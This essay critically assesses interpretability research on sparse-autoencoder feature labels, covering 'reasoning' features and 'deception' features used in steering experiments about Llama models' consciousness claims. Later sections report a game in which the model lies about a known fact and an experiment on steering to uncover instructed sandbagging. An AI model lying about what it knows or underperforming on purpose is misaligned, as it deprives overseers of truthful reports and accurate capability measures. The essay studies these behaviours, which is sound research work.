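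Galichin and colleagues also support their label with evidence of where the features first appear. They counted a feature's direction as present in an SAE if the SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 directions were present in an SAE trained on the original Llama model, before the model learned to reason at length. After further training on reasoning text, still with the original model, 4% were present. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 to 60% were present.

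This is decent evidence that the feature doesn't simply detect words in the input, since the original model read the same words. The feature could still represent being about to write "wait", because the model learned to write such words in reasoning training. The absence of a direction also doesn't show that the original model couldn't reason. *Base Models Know How to Reason* (2025) used steering vectors to produce a range of reasoning behaviours in models without reasoning training.

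### Whether longer answers explain the gain

Longer output could raise accuracy on its own. On MATH-500, the unsteered model got 34 of 500 answers wrong, and steering with the best feature produced a net gain of 11 correct answers. Rechecking every answer might fix that many, even though most were already right. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the token that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially raised accuracy on AIME-style problems.

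But longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested that technique, called s1, on a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH-500, the reasoning grew from 3,800 to 5,000 tokens and accuracy stayed about the same (78.9% before, 78.1% after). On GPQA, it grew by only 8%, but accuracy rose from 33.8% to 44.4%, a larger gain than any SAE feature achieved there. Another method in the comparison, α1, raised average accuracy from 36.2% to 41.2% while shortening the reasoning by almost a quarter.

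Length also explains the differences between the steered features poorly. On MATH-500 and GPQA, the feature that produced the longest reasoning gave the smallest gain of the six that helped. On AIME, the feature that produced the longest reasoning tied for the smallest gain.

Length alone could therefore explain some of the gains from the five features that lengthened the reasoning, but not the gains from feature 61104. Researchers could test this directly by making the unsteered model continue until its reasoning on each problem was as long as the steered model's. If its accuracy rose by the same amount, the steering result would not support the label "reasoning" over "keep writing".

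### The same SAE but different features

Ma and colleagues used the same model, layer and SAE as Galichin and colleagues for part of their work, but their failure rates can't be applied to feature 61104 or any other feature in the earlier study. They selected features by comparing reasoning with web text instead of using ReasonScore, and they don't report how many of the earlier study's 46 features were among their candidates.

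They did not steer with any of those features either. Their steering experiment used three features of Gemma 3 12B, also at twice the maximum activation. AIME accuracy was 26.7% without steering. It fell to 20% and 10% with two of the features and did not change with the third. GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe the results as "minimal changes or degradations", but the largest loss was 24 points, and 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues had tuned the strength for their own model, and it may have been too strong for Gemma. A feature that represented reasoning could do the same damage when pushed too hard, so these losses, like the earlier gains, are weak evidence about whether the label is right.

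Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They allow that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features. They already have the SAE, so they could easily run their word-insertion test on the 46 original features. Those features might do badly, because ReasonScore selects for activation around ten particular words, but until someone runs the test, the label "reasoning" is neither confirmed nor refuted for them.

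## Features labelled "deception" and reports of experience

A wrong "reasoning" label doesn't change how good the steered model is at maths, but a wrong label does more harm when researchers use it as a premise. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used steering to suppress features labelled as being about deception and role-play. A model then claimed far more often to be conscious, and they took this as evidence that such claims are not an act. A Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Berg states the conclusion in its title, *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*.

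Berg and colleagues' argument is about whether the model's reports of experience are honest, so it depends on what the features mean. They do not claim that the model is conscious.

### The experiment and its controls

The model was Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had trained the SAE on an intermediate layer and described it in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The first prompt told the model to "focus on any focus itself", to keep feeding its output back into its input, and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. After the model replied, the researchers asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. A second language model judged whether the answer reported an experience.

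Berg and colleagues describe the features only as related to deception and role-play. They give no other criterion for choosing them, and they report no check of when the features are active. They steered with six of them separately, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6 on Goodfire's scale, and collected ten answers at each strength. Berg and colleagues also published the data behind these curves on their website:

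| Feature label | Claims at −0.6 | Claims at +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 10% |
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 0% |

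Without steering, the model claimed to be conscious 30% of the time. All six curves share this figure, so it probably comes from a single set of ten answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The rise to an average of 85% under suppression is too large for that uncertainty to explain, but the fall to 10% under amplification is less certain.

In the main test, the researchers steered the model with two to four randomly chosen features at once. The model generated claims of being conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 with them amplified.

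They added three controls. In the first, they replaced the opening prompt with a request for a history of the Roman Empire, a request for ideas about consciousness, or nothing. None of the outputs then contained a claim of experience, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. In the second, they steered the model on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, to test whether suppression simply undoes safety training. In the third, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

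The paper reports no steering with unrelated features or random directions, so it doesn't show how much other interventions of the same size would have changed the answers.

### The step that needs the label

The argument runs as follows:

1. The features control deception and role-play in the model.
2. Suppressing them therefore makes its answers more honest.
3. With the features suppressed, the model claims experience more often.
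4. So the claims are not mere role-play.

Berg and colleagues add that models may instead be "roleplaying their denials of experience". Only step 3 is an observation. Step 1 requires the label to be right in the sense that the features drive deceptive behaviour, not just that they are active on texts about deception. Without step 1, the experiment shows only that pushing the model along certain directions changes its answer to one question.

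Berg and colleagues also argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer. This result refutes only the combination of two assumptions, that the claims are role-play and that the feature labels are right. Berg and colleagues reject the first, but a reader who was already confident that the claims are role-play could just as consistently reject the second.

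Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Suppose that the claims have a prior probability of 0.8 of being role-play, and that the labels have an independent probability $\ell$ of being right. If both hold, give the observed result a probability of 0.05. If the labels are right and the claims are not role-play, make it 0.6. If the labels are wrong, the result tells us nothing about role-play, so make it 0.2 either way. After the experiment, the probability that the claims are not role-play is

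$$\frac{0.12\,\ell + 0.04\,(1-\ell)}{0.16\,\ell + 0.2\,(1-\ell)}$$

The probability of the conclusion rises from 0.2 to 0.34 if $\ell$ is 0.3, to 0.50 if $\ell$ is 0.6 and to 0.68 if $\ell$ is 0.9. The same trials, with the same tiny p-value, can therefore leave the conclusion improbable or fairly probable, depending on how much one trusted the labels beforehand. More trials would not help much, because they would only make step 3 more certain.

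The labels on the six features could all share one mistake, such as confusing texts about deception with the act of deceiving. All six curves would then agree and be misleading in the same way, so the six features don't provide six independent pieces of evidence.

### Other labels that fit the steering

The published answers give some reason to suspect that mistake. With the features amplified, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" in one answer and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness" in another. A model pushed towards the subject of pretence might well write this, much as Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the bridge. It would then deny being conscious because it was describing its awareness as fake, whether or not the denial was honest. As with the gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the "deception" label may name only a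 topic.

The results for the sixth feature in the table, "concealing artificial nature", are especially hard to reconcile with a literal reading of its label. At +0.6 the model never claimed to be conscious, and its sample answers under amplification repeatedly describe it as a program, though on that reading amplification should make it hide that it is a machine. Berg and colleagues can reply that the denial is itself the performance, but that reply assumes what the experiment was meant to test.

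The possible labels differ in what they predict when somebody knows the right answer:

| What the features might mean | Known facts, features suppressed | Known facts, features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | Fewer lies where the model has a reason to lie | More lies |
| Pretence as a topic | Little change | More false answers and talk of fakery |
| Trained disclaimers about being an AI | No change | No change |
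| Hedging | Firmer answers, right or wrong | More evasive answers |
| Reluctance to agree | More "yes", true or not | More "no", true or not |

Hedging looks doubtful as an interpretation of these features, because amplifying them produces flat denials such as "No. I am not subjectively conscious." Reluctance to agree is harder to rule out from the consciousness question alone, because answering "yes" also claims experience. Asking the steered model whether it *lacks* experience would separate agreeing from claiming experience, but the researchers used only one wording.

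### What the truthfulness benchmark rules out

The TruthfulQA results make two alternative explanations less likely. If suppression merely made the model more agreeable, the model should have accepted more misconceptions. If suppression merely removed disclaimers about being an AI, answers about health or economics should not have changed. Yet the model's answers scored as more truthful under suppression than under amplification in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. The results are less clear about hedging, because the judging model had to label every answer truthful or deceptive, and an evasive answer could have received either label.

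However, the benchmark does not distinguish features for deceiving from features for pretence as a topic, because the paper gives no score for the unsteered model. If that score was 0.30, suppression made the answers more accurate, as Berg and colleagues' reading requires. If it was 0.44, suppression did not change accuracy, and the whole gap comes from amplification making the answers worse. If it was 0.60, steering in either direction made them worse. The paper's statement that suppression "increased" factual accuracy is established only relative to amplification.

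Even a real improvement in accuracy would not show that the model had become more honest, because a model that repeats a misconception it has learned is wrong without deceiving anyone. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may lie on a general "honesty axis", but testing this requires facts that the model demonstrably knows and has some incentive to misstate.

### Lies about a known fact

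DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *The Secret Agenda*. They used the same model and Goodfire's SAE, and had the model play a party game between snails and slugs. The prompt made it the secret leader of the slugs, told it to play ruthlessly, and had the other players demand to know its side. The model had the correct answer in its prompt but replied that it was a snail.

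DeLeeuw and colleagues then steered with more than 100 features. One of them, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", is presumably the same feature as the one with that label in Berg and colleagues' set. The model lied with this feature at +1 and also at −1, a stronger suppression than any in the consciousness experiment. None of the features with deception-related labels stopped the lies when turned down fully. Steering could suppress other content, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

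This is direct evidence against step 2, though it has its own weaknesses. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials, and they acknowledge that the order to win at all costs favours lying. That order may have outweighed an effect that would appear under milder pressure. They also report that suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying, but made the model much less coherent. So the label might still describe what activates the feature, or even a minor influence on lying. But the result undermines the assumption that a model answers honestly when the feature is suppressed.

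*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a short forum report, describes an experiment in which researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to perform worse than it could, then tried to recover its true performance by steering. They compared five features related to deliberate underperformance with five related to general expertise and five unrelated ones. Steering recovered up to about a quarter of the hidden ability, but the results were mixed, and the relevant features did only slightly better than the unrelated ones. If steering an unrelated feature can partly undo a deliberate pretence, then the lack of a comparison with unrelated features in the consciousness experiment is an important omission.

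### Objections and the researchers' replies

The most common objection is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and that suppressing the features merely weakens the effect of this training. Berg and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that weakened training should also have produced claims of experience under the other opening prompts and made the model more willing to write violent or toxic text.

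The first reply is weaker than it looks. Under the self-focus prompt, the model was already claiming experience 30% of the time, so a push could easily tip it over. Raising 30% to 96% multiplies the odds by 56:

$$\frac{0.96/0.04}{0.30/0.70} = 56$$

Suppose, as an invented rate, that the model claims experience once in 5,000 answers under the other prompts. The same multiplication would raise that to only about 1.1%. With 20 trials for each of three prompts with the features suppressed, the researchers would see no claims about half the time. The zeros therefore do not show that the features matter only when a model attends to itself.

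The second reply is stronger. Suppression left the ratings for harmful content at or near the bottom of a five-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of safety training. (Amplification raised the toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05, so the features did affect responses to these prompts, contrary to what the paper's summary suggests.) But a model could learn to disclaim consciousness and to refuse toxic requests as separate habits, and suppression might weaken only one of them. Berg and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such partial interference, and they recommend repeating the work on models without safety training.

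Other critics accept that the features may concern deception but question what suppressing them does. Suppression might make the model represent itself as sentient rather than stop it from lying about itself. The model would answer "yes" in either case, so counting answers cannot show which explanation is right.

Another objection is that the opening prompt bans third-person explanations, which leaves the model little to write except first-person description. When one critic kept the ban but changed the subject to running, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about burning lungs and stinging sweat, though it has no lungs or skin. Berg and colleagues allow that a model might similarly imitate the way people describe their inner lives without internally representing this as role-play. Deception features would then play no part in the model's claims of experience, and suppressing them would leave the imitation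 in place, so step 4 would fail even if the labels were exactly right.

### Choosing features by their labels

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) warn that relying on labels written from activation patterns creates "potential circularity". This doubt also applies to the earlier work, though they don't present it as a correction. They steered the same model towards antisocial traits and compared two ways of finding features. In the first, they searched the labels for words such as "narcissistic". In the second, they had the model answer questionnaire items in a dark persona and in a kind one, then took the features whose activations differed most.

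They measured self-description with a personality questionnaire and behaviour with 12 invented situations, both scored from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Self-description | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features found by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 |

Steering the features found by label made the model describe itself as darker but did not make it choose darker actions. A claim to be conscious is also a self-description, and Berg and colleagues (2025) give only labels as evidence of what their features mean. Steering those features may also have changed little beyond what the model wrote about itself.

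The comparison involves only three features of each kind, and the five repeated runs measure how much the answers vary by chance, not how much they would vary with other features. So it can't establish that searching by label generally fails. It does show one case in which features with sensible labels changed the model's self-description but not its behaviour. Berg and Lulla also found that even the features chosen by contrast, including one labelled "Manipulation and control", left the model's answers about concealing a car's defect or letting a colleague take the blame unchanged.

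Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* carries a February 2026 notice that the company has deprecated its online tools, but Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* made the SAE public. Anyone able to run the model could record whether the six features are active when the unsteered model denies being conscious. If they are active, setting them to zero would show whether the denials depend on them. If they are inactive, suppressing them could not have worked by removing deception from the denials.
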